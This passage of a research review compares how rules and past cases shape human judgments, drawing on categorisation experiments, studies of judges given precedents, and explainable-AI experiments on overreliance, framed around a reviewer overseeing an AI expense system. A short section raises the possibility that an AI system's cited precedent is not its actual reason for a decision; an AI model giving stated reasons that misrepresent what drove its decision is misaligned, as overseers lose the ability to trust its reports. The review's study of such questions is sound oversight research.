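Without feedback, the model matched people's overall results fairly well when it took the exemplar route on 10 percent of objects. Both made about seven errors per run. Among objects that satisfied the rule, the model was 46 milliseconds faster on familiar-looking ones than on unfamiliar ones, and people were about 65 milliseconds faster. With feedback, the model matched people less well. The exemplar route is wrong half of the time in this task, so the model learned to avoid it. Its errors fell to about four, as people's did, but its speed advantage on familiar-looking objects shrank to 34 milliseconds, while people's grew to about 115. Even without feedback, the model's pattern of errors differed from people's, because it was equally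 accurate on familiar and unfamiliar objects that satisfied the rule.

People don't seem to be switching between a rule and a shortcut. Brumby and Hahn suspect that remembered examples help people recognise the parts they need to check to apply the rule. This would also explain why people so quickly rejected familiar-looking items that broke the rule. If they are right, telling a reviewer to ignore irrelevant similarities might not help much, because she may not be choosing to use them. Feedback still seems useful, since people who got it made fewer errors.

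Some psychologists doubt that judging by rule and judging by similarity are separate processes. Nosofsky and Johansen (2000) argue that a single process of comparing exemplars can explain many findings that others attribute to rules, provided that people shift their attention between features. Brumby and Hahn agree that someone who compared objects with the examples but attended only to the three features in the rule would sort them exactly as someone following the rule would. On either theory, the practical question for a reviewer is which features she attends to.

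### Faces, vague rules and empty corners

Similarity can also affect judgments about people. Bröder and colleagues describe a study by von Helversen, Herzog and Rieskamp in which participants judged candidates for a hypothetical job. A candidate's facial resemblance to other candidates influenced how competent participants thought that candidate was, and the influence seemed hard to avoid. A case file may include details such as a person's face, which a rule would leave out.

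Similarity probably influences judgments more under vague rules than under the precise ones in the experiments by Hahn and colleagues. Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, argue that most rules in expert and everyday use lack precise terms and mainly direct people's attention while they learn what to look for. In five experiments, features that looked familiar influenced people's classifications more than new-looking features that satisfied the rule equally well, even when people got the rule at the start. "The same route" in the travel policy is similarly vague. A reviewer who has seen several refusals involving the airport express might recognise that train as an alternative at once but hesitate over a regional train that serves the hotel just as well.

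Judging by rule and judging by similarity often lead to the same answer, so Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, looked for signs of each in people's eye movements. Earlier research had found that people recalling something tend to look at the place where they saw it, even if it is now empty. In this study, 48 students learned four geometric figures, each with its own number and corner of the screen. Later they saw a figure in the middle of the screen, on average for less than half a second, and estimated its number. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked at the empty corners before they answered.

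Seitz and colleagues also fitted RulEx-J to the answers. Students who relied more on similarity, by the model's estimate, tended to look at the corners more, though the correlation was modest (Kendall's τ = 0.25, p = 0.01). The 16 students who relied mainly on similarity looked at a corner in 55 percent of trials, compared with 31 percent for the 32 who relied mainly on the rule. Students who looked at any corner usually looked at only one, and in the similarity group it was often the corner of the most similar figure. If reviewers treat precedents the same way, the closest precedent might influence them much more than the rest.

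The two groups were about equally accurate overall but differed on extreme figures. The correct number for the largest figure was 29, higher than any the students had learned. On average, the rule group estimated about 25 and the similarity group about 22. A reviewer who knows only precedents about 90-euro taxis might likewise underestimate how unusual a 400-euro taxi is.

The study can't show whether looking at a corner makes people rely on similarity or relying on similarity makes them look there. The link comes from a task in which the number depended on two features multiplied together, and in a second study, where the features were added, people hardly looked at the corners. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that their way of fitting RulEx-J can overstate the use of rules when answers are noisy. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2023) developed a Bayesian version of RulEx-J in *Measuring the mixture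 of rule-based and exemplar-based processes in judgment*.

### A reviewer with a rule and examples

Suppose the expense system refuses a claim for an 80-euro taxi from a ferry terminal, stating its rule about fares and trains and citing two earlier refusals of airport taxis. A train was running from the terminal, so the rule covers the claim. The findings of Hahn and colleagues suggest that the reviewer might take slightly longer to see this than with another airport taxi, and might occasionally conclude, wrongly, that the rule doesn't apply. If she overrode the refusal for that reason, that would be underreliance.

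Allen and Brooks's lookalikes suggest a more dangerous situation, such as an airport claim that matches an earlier refusal in every respect except that a strike had stopped the trains. The rule no longer supports a refusal, but the precedent still appears to fit. Thibaut and Gelaes's experiments suggest that the closest matches are the most likely to interfere with a rule, and a system that automatically retrieves the most similar past case will tend to find them. None of these experiments tested whether it would help to point out the differences as well, as HYPO does.

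These experiments give little indication of how often a reviewer of AI decisions would go wrong, because participants gave their own answers and had no AI recommendation to accept or reject. An error rate of 5 or 8 percent is therefore not a rate of overreliance, and it cannot be used to calculate RAIR or RSR. A wrong recommendation could easily make a misleading precedent more persuasive. Participants in the studies by Hahn and colleagues also looked at the examples before judging and then relied on memory, whereas AI systems usually show examples next to the decision, as in one bird-identification experiment that combined them with highlighted features. A reviewer who can see the old case can compare it with the new one point by point, which might protect her from a superficial likeness or might give that likeness more influence.

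The biggest difference is that the rule in the experiments by Hahn and colleagues was always right, so the best strategy was to ignore irrelevant similarity. The finance reviewer can't assume her rule is right. If nobody has told her about the agreement to pay for taxis after 22:00, a recent claim that the company paid despite the old rule may be her only clue that the rule is out of date. Hahn and colleagues suggested in 2002 that people may keep track of similarity for much the same reason. Most rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and a case that looks unlike all the earlier ones may be one of them. They proposed adding exceptions to the task to see whether people would then rely more on similarity.

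## Experiments with judges given precedents, rules and standards

Unlike the students who sorted invented animals, judges are trained in using past cases. They also write down their reasons, so researchers can compare what a judge cites with what changed the decision. That comparison takes an experiment, because researchers can't tell from a single judgment that cites a precedent whether the judge would have decided differently without it. They can give judges different precedents at random and see whether the outcomes differ.

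### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower chamber had convicted a man of aiding and abetting war crimes. The tribunal's statute punishes aiding and abetting but does not define it. The judges could read both sides' briefs, the agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. They affirmed or reversed the conviction and briefly explained why.

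The researchers randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent either supported the conviction or weakly supported reversing it. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful, nationalist Serb. Neither description was legally relevant to whether he had committed the crime.

The precedent had no detectable effect, but affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent (p < 0.01). Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more. The judges never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons. They wrote about the precedent, other legal points and policy, so a reader would have thought they had decided on the law.

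The result for the precedent is weaker than it sounds, because 32 judges are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If 16 judges got each precedent, and 14 affirmed in one group but only 8 in the other, the difference would still just miss the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054 on Fisher's exact test). The precedent for reversal also gave the judges little to follow. Its definition of aiding and abetting would have cleared this defendant, but the tribunal had not discussed the definition at length, and the outcome had not depended on it. In Horty's reason model, such a definition doesn't constrain later courts, because it wasn't the reason for the decision. So the judges may have been right to give it little weight, though that wouldn't explain why they treated the two defendants so differently.

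### The same appeal in seven countries

*Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent for reversal. It was a disguised version of the tribunal's decision in the real case, so its facts were identical to those in front of the judges. The precedent for affirming was also strong, because in it another panel of the same tribunal had rejected that decision at length.

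| What differed between the groups | Gap in affirmance rate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent for affirming or strong precedent for reversing | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Precedent for affirming or weak precedent for reversing | 5 points | 0.19 |
| Unsympathetic or sympathetic defendant | 9 points | 0.06 |

All three gaps are in the expected direction, but none is statistically significant. The judges also chose a prison sentence after reading instructions that used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. Those who saw a longer example tended to give longer sentences (rank correlation 0.16, p < 0.01). A precedent that includes an amount of money might influence a reviewer in the same way, even if she decides that the precedent doesn't apply.

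Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent has little effect on judges, at most not much more than sympathy or an arbitrary number does. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio between the two strongest precedents runs from 0.7 to 4.0. An odds ratio of 4 would mean, for example, that 80 percent of judges affirm with one precedent and 50 percent with the other, which most lawyers would probably call a large effect. So the study makes it unlikely that precedent decided this case for most judges, but it doesn't rule out a substantial influence.

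Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the gaps were about twice as large, at 11 and 10 points, but these could also be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.17). A citation was a weak sign, at best, that the precedent had influenced the judge. Precedent did not matter more in the United States and India, whose legal systems officially treat it as binding. American judges affirmed more often when they had the weak precedent for reversal than when they had the one for affirming. In India, every judge who got the strong precedent for reversal still affirmed.

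China was the exception. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) describes an experiment with 48 judges there. Sixty percent reversed the conviction when they had the strong precedent for reversal, compared with 14 and 18 percent when they had the other two precedents, a highly significant difference. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official Guiding Cases, and in surveys most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. The judges in the experiment spent 13 percent of their time reading the precedent and 4 percent reading the statute, but only 29 percent mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

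The American judges in the first study cited a precedent that made no detectable difference to their decisions, while many of the Chinese judges seem to have followed one without mentioning it. The contrast fits the idea that judges write the reasons expected in their legal system. But the two groups were small and had different precedents, and a result from one country out of seven could partly be luck.

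Precedent clearly determines outcomes in some real cases. Since the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that the constitution protects same-sex marriage, every American court has followed it, as Spamann and colleagues point out. Lower courts know that a higher court would reverse them if they didn't, and everyone agrees on what the case stands for. Neither was true in the experiment. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), the published version of the study, describes the precedents as horizontal, meaning they came from the same level of court, and no one was going to review the judges' decisions. *Obergefell* itself cites more than 100 precedents, none of them directly on point. Spamann and colleagues suspect that these looser precedents have little effect on decisions, however persuasive they look in an opinion.

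Most past claims in a finance department are precedents of this looser kind. The judges' task also resembled the reviewer's, since both had to uphold or overturn someone else's decision. However, the experiment can't show how often the judges upheld a wrong decision. Two panels of the real tribunal disagreed about the law, so there was no agreed answer to measure overreliance against.

### A car accident under a rule or a standard

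In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case, which was more familiar to them than a war-crimes tribunal. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The judges had to decide which state's law applied, which could determine whether damages were capped.

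Half of the experiment was set in a fictional courtroom in Wyoming, where a rule requires judges to apply the law of the place of the accident. The other half was set in South Dakota, where a standard requires them to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under the standard, when the driver and the victim share a home state, that state's law generally applies. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party.

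In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time under the rule and less than half of the time under the standard. In a 2021 draft, they reported weak evidence that the law mattered and stronger evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published abstract they describe the evidence for both as weak at best.

Even 77 percent is low for a rule that a first-year law student could apply. Many judges awarded full compensation when the law seemed to require a cap, perhaps because they thought the cap was unfair, much as a finance reviewer might approve a taxi fare for an employee with a broken leg. If so, a reviewer may not apply even a clear rule when she dislikes the result.

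Judges who were supposed to apply the standard often followed the rule about the place of the accident instead, according to the researchers' summary, which Lutzi (2023) introduces on a legal blog in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. They may have learned the older rule first, or found it easier. The norm a judge was told to apply therefore did not reliably indicate which norm shaped the decision. The researchers also mention some bias in favour of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

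Sympathy had no detectable effect this time. Perhaps an injured motorist and a careless driver arouse weaker feelings than a hateful nationalist accused of war crimes. The first study, which had half as many judges, may also have overestimated the effect, as the nine-point gap among 299 judges suggests.

Holste and Spamann (2025) review this research in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and find that few experiments have directly tested how much the law affects judges' decisions. They call the effect in those few "puzzlingly weak". They warn against inferring the law's effect from studies of bias, since a decision that known biases don't explain could be due to the law or to a bias nobody has measured.

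### Arguments, politics and training

A rule can also constrain decisions less when someone argues about it. In *For the Sake of Argument* (Sheppard and Moshirnia, 2013), law students and recent graduates played the judge in a politically divisive case. Some had to apply a bright-line rule, which leaves little room for interpretation, while others had more freedom. Some also read legal arguments.

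Arguments affected decisions only under the bright-line rule. Participants who read them were less likely to follow the rule's plain meaning and more likely to choose the outcome they personally preferred. Sheppard and Moshirnia suggest that arguments spare people the effort of finding a respectable way to reach the result they already want. This would explain why arguments had no effect when the law was looser, since people already had room to choose that result.

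This is a reason for caution about adding further justification to a rule that overseers will apply. Suppose the expense system states its rule about fares and trains, then adds three paragraphs on the policy's purpose and how the company has treated similar claims. A reviewer who wants to pay might find an excuse in those paragraphs, and one who wants to refuse might find an excuse to ignore an exception. But nobody in the study was reviewing an AI decision, and law students turn out to be a poor substitute for judges.

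Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the war-crimes appeal with 91 students from elite US law schools and compared their decisions with those of 31 federal judges. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy, while the reverse was true of the judges. Students have recently sat exams that reward finding and applying the right authority, so they may treat a case as another exam. Judges have more practice at deciding how much weight to give a precedent, and perhaps more confidence in their sense of a fair result.

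Legal experience seems to protect judges from at least one kind of bias. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), tested 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone answered questions about their cultural values and contested risks such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. They also interpreted the law in two problems, one about littering and one about disclosure, which the researchers designed to trigger political bias.

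Members of the public interpreted the law in ways that matched their cultural values, but judges and lawyers with very different values mostly reached the same answers. Law students showed only modestly less bias than the public. The judges were still divided about climate change and marijuana along the same cultural lines as everyone else, so they were not less partisan people in general. Kahan and colleagues think legal training and experience teach people to notice the legally relevant features of a case. This ability, which the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called situation sense, works for legal reasoning but not for other subjects.

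This result is hard to reconcile with the war-crimes appeal, where a legally irrelevant trait swayed judges. One difference is that Kahan and colleagues tested political and cultural values, while Spamann and Klöhn tested feelings about a particular person. The law may also have been clearer in the littering and disclosure problems, so experienced readers could agree on an answer. In the war-crimes appeal, a judge could write a respectable opinion for either side, and sympathy may have decided which side the judge chose.

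If Kahan and colleagues are right, a reviewer's experience should help her most with the kind of case she has handled for years. Someone who has processed taxi claims for a decade may resist irrelevant details in those claims but could be as biased as anyone else when reviewing the AI system's decisions about medical leave.

### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Like the students, it followed the precedent and was unaffected by sympathy. The researchers then tried to make it decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to take sympathy into account. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

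*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog summary of the study, attributes this formalism to the model's architecture. A few failed prompts on one model are weak evidence for that. The language model Claude wrote the summary and Posner and Saran lightly edited it, so the claim may be stronger than it would have been had they written it themselves.

They later tested newer models on the car accident. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 followed the law in 100 percent of its decisions, compared with 52 percent for Klerman and Spamann's judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. The judges' 52 percent is hard to reconcile with the 77 percent under the rule. If half of the judges had the rule, an overall rate of 52 percent would leave only 27 percent under the standard. A gap of 50 points among 61 judges would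 be highly significant, yet *Silicon Formalism* describes the difference between rule and standard as not significant. The two figures probably measure compliance differently.

The researchers themselves raise a more basic objection to the comparison. They count every departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. That is reasonable under the Wyoming rule. But South Dakota's standard requires judges to decide which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute, and a judge who thinks the place of the accident matters more than the parties' home may be using the discretion the standard gives her. On this view, some of the 48 percent of decisions counted as errors were good judging, and a perfect score under a standard may be a sign that the model treated it as a rule.

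The objection doesn't apply to the rule, which gave judges no such discretion, yet they departed from it too. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the human judges had sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. He still doubted that consistency makes the models better judges, observing that law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want them on the bench.

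Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found similar rigidity in AI models in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while the humans balanced the two. Providing precedents or requiring reasons affected people's decisions but made little difference to the models' decisions.

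This seems to contradict the war-crimes experiments, in which precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and barely affected judges. The tasks may explain the difference. In Katz and Zamir's cases, a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome. A model that already follows the rule doesn't need a precedent, while a person torn between the two might welcome one. In the war-crimes appeal, the statute didn't define the crime, so a model could follow the law only by taking the definition from the precedent. The same precedent may therefore have much more effect when there is no clear rule.

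These results suggest that human reviewers and AI systems could make different kinds of mistakes. A model that rigidly applies the rule about fares and trains will refuse the employee with the broken leg every time, and a human reviewer would probably notice the mistake. But the reviewer may also approve a charming colleague's claim that should be refused, which the model would be less likely to do. The reviewer helps only if her departures from the rule are better than chance, which none of these experiments measured.

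### When the written reason is not the cause

Suppose the finance reviewer upholds a refusal and notes that it is consistent with the March claim. Her real reason might be that the employee was rude on the phone. She needn't be lying, since people are often unaware of what influences them, and the March claim may be a good reason for the decision. But a manager who checked her notes would find nothing wrong, just as a reader of the federal judges' opinions would have found no sign of sympathy.

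The same caution applies to an AI system that cites a precedent, because the precedent may not be its actual reason for the decision. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner said in his lecture that language models learn from the official story in judicial opinions, which leaves out much of what moves judges. A model could therefore learn to write the reasons that judges give without learning when those reasons matter. Posner also doubted that a model's stated reasons motivate its decisions.

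Random variation exposed the gap in the judges' reasons, and a company could use the same method. It could send copies of a claim to different reviewers, changing only the precedent in some copies and only the tone of the employee's letter in others. If the decisions change with the tone but not with the precedent, the reviewers' notes about precedent are weak evidence of why they decided as they did. The company could test the AI system similarly by removing the cited precedent from its records and running the claim again.

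Small influences take many decisions to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a nine-point gap, such as 85 percent of refusals upheld in one group and 76 percent in the other, the company would need about 300 decisions in each group. Researchers can rarely recruit that many judges, but a large finance department may handle that many taxi claims in a month.

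## Experiments comparing stated rules with past cases as AI explanations

Computer scientists have tested people who could overrule an AI system, unlike the judges in these experiments, who had no AI system to overrule. In a handful of the computer scientists' experiments, some participants got a past case as the explanation and others got a rule. The earliest measured only which one people found more convincing.

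### Convincing explanations for blood-alcohol predictions

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, built a system that predicts blood-alcohol levels from past cases. According to Gates and Leake's *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, the study tested how convincing 37 participants found predictions given with no explanation, with the past case behind the prediction, or with a rule. Predictions were significantly more convincing with a case than with a rule. Gates and Leake know of no earlier experiment that tested past cases as explanations on people.

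Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, argue that cases convince people because they are real evidence. Suppose an AI system predicts that a man who drank six units on an empty stomach is over the driving limit. It could cite another man of the same weight who drank the same amount and failed a blood test, or state a rule that anyone who drinks more than five units within two hours is over the limit. The user can accept the blood test as fact but has to decide whether the rule is valid.

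But the prediction can be wrong even when the blood test is genuine, for instance because the new man stopped drinking hours ago. A rating of convincingness doesn't measure whether people notice such errors. If people rate the rule at 4 out of 5 when the prediction is right and 2 when it is wrong, but rate the case at 4.5 either way, and half of the predictions are right, then the case averages 4.5 and the rule averages 3, even though only the rule helps people notice errors.

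Researchers also chose cases for how convincing they would be. Nugent and Cunningham wanted cases that reinforce the system's prediction. They describe a proposal by Doyle and colleagues to cite a case that lies between the new one and the decision boundary, instead of the most similar one. For the man who drank six units, that could be someone who drank five and was still over the limit. Such a case is more persuasive and also a better reason for the prediction, because under the result model of precedent, if five units were enough, six must be. But this works only if the user knows whether each feature counts for or against the prediction. Blood alcohol rises for a while after the last drink and then falls, so an extra half hour can count either way.

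Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, later added a figure for the system's confidence and a text explaining how the feature values in the two cases affected the prediction. According to Gates and Leake, the system also cited an opposing case when its confidence was low, much as HYPO does. In a preliminary test with 12 people, such cautions seemed to reduce users' confidence. This was a drawback for the researchers, who wanted to instil confidence, but a reviewer should be less confident in an uncertain prediction. Researchers who score explanations by how convincing they are may therefore reject the ones that help reviewers most.

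### What people learned about an insulin system

van der Waa and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. They invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal, and asked people without diabetes to imagine being the patient. One group saw the advice with a rule, another saw it with two past examples, and a third saw only the advice. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so none of the results depend on how well a particular method generates them.

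In the first experiment, 45 people, about 15 in each group, worked through 18 situations. Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and temperature. Participants then saw 30 new situations without advice. For each one, they had to predict what the system would advise and name the factor that decided it.

People who had seen rules named the deciding factor more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation (p < .001). Examples made no detectable difference compared with no explanation (p = .796). The task was fairly easy, since people without explanations named the right factor nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

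Neither format detectably helped people predict the advice itself (p = .264). The paper prints the same test statistic for this result as for naming the factor, which must be a misprint, but its discussion consistently describes the result as not significant. Someone can know that the temperature decides the dose without knowing whether 27 degrees is hot enough. The rules did state the thresholds, but participants had to remember them. A finance reviewer who can consult the travel policy while working has an easier task. Most participants who had seen explanations also said it was hard to apply them to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

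The rule group had a stronger sense of understanding the system than the group without explanations did (p = .001). But across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system did not correlate with how well they predicted it (r = −.007).

### Following wrong insulin advice

The second experiment, with 45 new participants, measured persuasive power, which van der Waa and colleagues define as an explanation's capacity to make people follow advice whether or not it is correct. This time the system was right only two-thirds of the time, because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, people needed more insulin above 26 degrees, but the system didn't account for heat until the temperature passed 31. Its thresholds for exercise and stress were wrong in similar ways.

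The system therefore resembled one that applies an outdated travel policy. Participants could learn about the faults in 18 practice rounds, with feedback after each decision on whether it was correct. Someone who saw a limit of 31 degrees next to a mistake at 28 could have worked out that the limit was too high. But the practice rounds included only six errors, which is few for learning about three faulty thresholds.

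In the 30 test rounds, participants saw the system's advice and chose a dose. Rules and examples both made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did (p = .049 for rules and p < .001 for examples), but accuracy did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = .192).

The researchers conclude that explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. They did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, but some arithmetic supports their conclusion. Suppose an explanation makes someone follow the advice in three more of the 30 rounds. If she can't tell good advice from bad, on average two of those three will be right and one will be wrong, so she gets one more answer correct. Her accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points, a gain that could easily go undetected with 15 people per group. If her accuracy didn't change, half of the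 extra advice she followed must have been wrong. If none of it was wrong, she would get three more answers correct, a gain of 10 points. The accuracy gains in the experiment were small, though with so few people a larger true gain is possible.

The example group followed the advice more often than the rule group (p = .068). If the two formats were equally persuasive, a gap at least this large would still occur in about 7 of 100 such experiments. The result therefore falls short of the usual standard for concluding that examples persuade people more than rules do. It also doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive, because an experiment with 15 people in each group has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. Treated as an ordinary t-test, the result is compatible with anything from no difference to a gap of nearly one and a half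 standard deviations in favour of examples.

Examples clearly beat no explanation and rules only just did, but this doesn't show that examples are more persuasive than rules, because the tests compared each format with the control group and not with the other format. The figure of .049 for rules is also fragile, because the researchers left out one person in the rule group who had followed only a third of the advice, and they report that this changed the results. Including that person would bring the rule group's average closer to that of the group without explanations and further from that of the example group.

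Even a significant difference would not have shown that past cases are inherently more persuasive than rules. People who saw the examples learned that the same advice had proved correct in a similar situation, and that different advice had proved correct in a different one. The rules came with no such record of success. A fairer test would remove that record from the examples or add one to the rules.

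Participants also seem to have judged the system's reliability largely by assumption. In both experiments, they estimated on average that it was right 75 percent of the time. It was always right in the first, though they weren't told this, and right 67 percent of the time in the second.

### Inductive, abductive and deductive explanations

Federico Maria Cau and colleagues have run larger experiments with explanation formats based on three kinds of reasoning, taken from the philosopher Charles Peirce. In induction, people infer a general pattern from particular cases. In deduction, they apply a general rule to a case. In abduction, they look for the most likely explanation of what they see. The researchers implemented these formats differently for each task, so the labels do not reliably indicate what participants saw.

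| Task | "Inductive" | "Abductive" | "Deductive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a handwritten digit | three similar digits | heat map of the areas that counted most | a written sentence about the digit |
| Judging whether a review is good, average or bad | three similar reviews | the review with important words highlighted | the ten most important words for each verdict, with weights |
| Buying or selling a stock | three similar past days | market indicators, coloured by their influence | market indicators tested against thresholds |

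Only the stock-trading task included if-then rules. The "deductive" explanation of a review was a feature-based justification, so the results for digits and reviews are better evidence about similar cases than about rules.

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions Under Different Levels of Uncertainty* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) covers the first two tasks, in which 659 people read a digit and 665 judged a review. Each person made a single decision, and the AI was right on half of the items. The researchers estimated how certain the AI was about each item but did not show participants this estimate.

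Examples performed worst when the AI was confident but wrong about a digit. When the explanation was three similar digits, people's odds of answering correctly were about an eighth of their odds with no explanation (a log-odds difference of −2.09). Someone with a 70 percent chance of reading the digit correctly without an explanation would have about a 22 percent chance with the examples. People also did much worse with examples than with the heat map.

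Poor faithfulness was probably not the reason, because the researchers chose the examples with a simpler model that gave the same answer as the AI on every test image. But all the examples belonged to the class the AI had predicted. If the AI misread a sloppy 4 as a 9, people saw three 9s that looked like the sloppy digit and none of the 4s that might have looked just as similar. A reviewer has the same problem when an expense system cites only past refusals.

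The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because Cau and colleagues used different digits for each format. The AI was both confident and wrong on only two of the eight digits in each format, one that people found easy to read and one that they found hard. The large effect could therefore partly reflect two unusually misleading digits. Solving this would require showing the same digits with every format, rather than recruiting more participants.

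The results for reviews were weaker, with examples having no significant effect on accuracy. Compared with no explanation, examples made little difference to how often people agreed with the AI when it was confident, but all three formats increased agreement when it was uncertain. Cau and colleagues conclude that examples led to overreliance in both tasks, but the review results don't clearly show that examples did so more than the other formats.

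Explanations also did not make it clear to people when the AI was unsure. In both tasks, participants recognised the AI's uncertainty on only about 22 percent of the items where that uncertainty was high. They were not much better at recognising their own limits. Among people who got a difficult review and felt very confident about their answer, 211 out of 284 were wrong.

### Rules and examples for stock trades

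Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, compared examples with real threshold rules. Their 184 participants had little or no trading experience. Each decided four times whether to buy or sell a stock, based on whether they expected its price to rise over the next week, and earned 50 pence for each correct decision. They saw a price chart, five market indicators, the AI's prediction and its confidence as a percentage.

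Every participant saw each format once, including one with no explanation, and the researchers assigned formats to stocks at random. This makes the comparison much fairer than the one with digits. The AI was right about 71 percent of the time in testing, but the researchers again selected equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was confident, people made more correct decisions with rules or coloured indicators than with examples. They agreed more often with the AI's correct predictions and less often with its wrong ones. Rules therefore seem to have helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, as a reviewer needs to do. The advantage did not extend to low-confidence predictions, and because coloured indicators had it too, it may come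 from pointing people to the indicators that mattered rather than from stating a rule.

Examples may have done badly because they gave people more work. To learn from three similar days, participants had to compare five indicators across all of them, although they had struggled to interpret the indicators for even one day. Cau and colleagues had predicted this problem. The examples also showed what the AI had predicted for each past day but not what the price then did, so people couldn't tell whether the prediction had been right. In this way, the past days resembled earlier refusals that nobody had reviewed. In the insulin experiment, by contrast, every example ended in success.

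### Four formats for loan decisions

In their 2025 experiment, Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Some had no AI, some had only the AI's advice, and the rest also had one of four kinds of explanation:

- The example-based explanation showed the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each, and highlighted every detail that differed from the new application.
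- The rule-based explanation listed the conditions that led to the decision. The researchers required each rule to match the AI's prediction at least 95 percent of the time when its conditions held.
- The feature-based explanation was a bar chart of how much each detail counted for or against the loan.
- The counterfactual explanation showed three altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's decision.

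Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without it. They knew the AI had been right 83 percent of the time in testing, but in the main session it was wrong on three of the eight applications.

Of the people who had AI advice, 72, 73 and 85 percent accepted the wrong advice on those three loans. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, and the figures combine all the formats, so they can't be used to tell whether rules or examples led to more overreliance. A high confidence figure next to the advice more than tripled the odds that someone would agree with the AI. On one loan where the AI was right but had low confidence, only 44 percent accepted its advice, fewer than accepted any of its errors.

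Neither rules nor examples had a detectable effect on accuracy. With 48 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Feature-based and counterfactual explanations came closer to a significant improvement in accuracy (p = .035 and p = .015), but missed the .01 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

The benefit of counterfactuals may have come almost entirely from helping people reject the AI's wrong advice. Cau and Spano instead emphasise an exploratory analysis in which counterfactuals increased reliance on correct advice. But in a yes-or-no decision, following correct advice is the same as being accurate, and their accuracy analysis shows almost no gain when the advice was correct. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, but correct advice reduced that benefit by 0.84. If wrong advice was the baseline,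 as in the group's earlier studies, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds that people rejected the AI's errors. This reading of an exploratory result needs a direct test.

A counterfactual describes a case that never happened, so it is neither a precedent nor a rule. But it can reveal the part of a system's rule that matters to the decision. If the reviewer read that the expense system would have paid for the same ride at 59 euros, she would learn about the 60-euro limit. If she read that landing at 23:30 would have made no difference, she might realise that the system didn't take into account the agreement on late arrivals.

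### Why preferences and proxy tasks mislead

Participants' opinions would not have shown which format was best for loans. Eleven people said the examples were easy to understand and quick to use, while eleven complained that the examples lacked detail and were hard to trust. Twelve people found the rules useful, and twelve found them hard to understand or missed the reasoning behind them. People rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature-based explanations, although counterfactuals may have helped them most.

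*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) compares proxy tasks, in which people predict what an AI will decide, with actual tasks, in which they make the decision with its help. According to Cau and colleagues, participants worked on a nutrition problem with either examples or the general rules behind the AI's recommendation.

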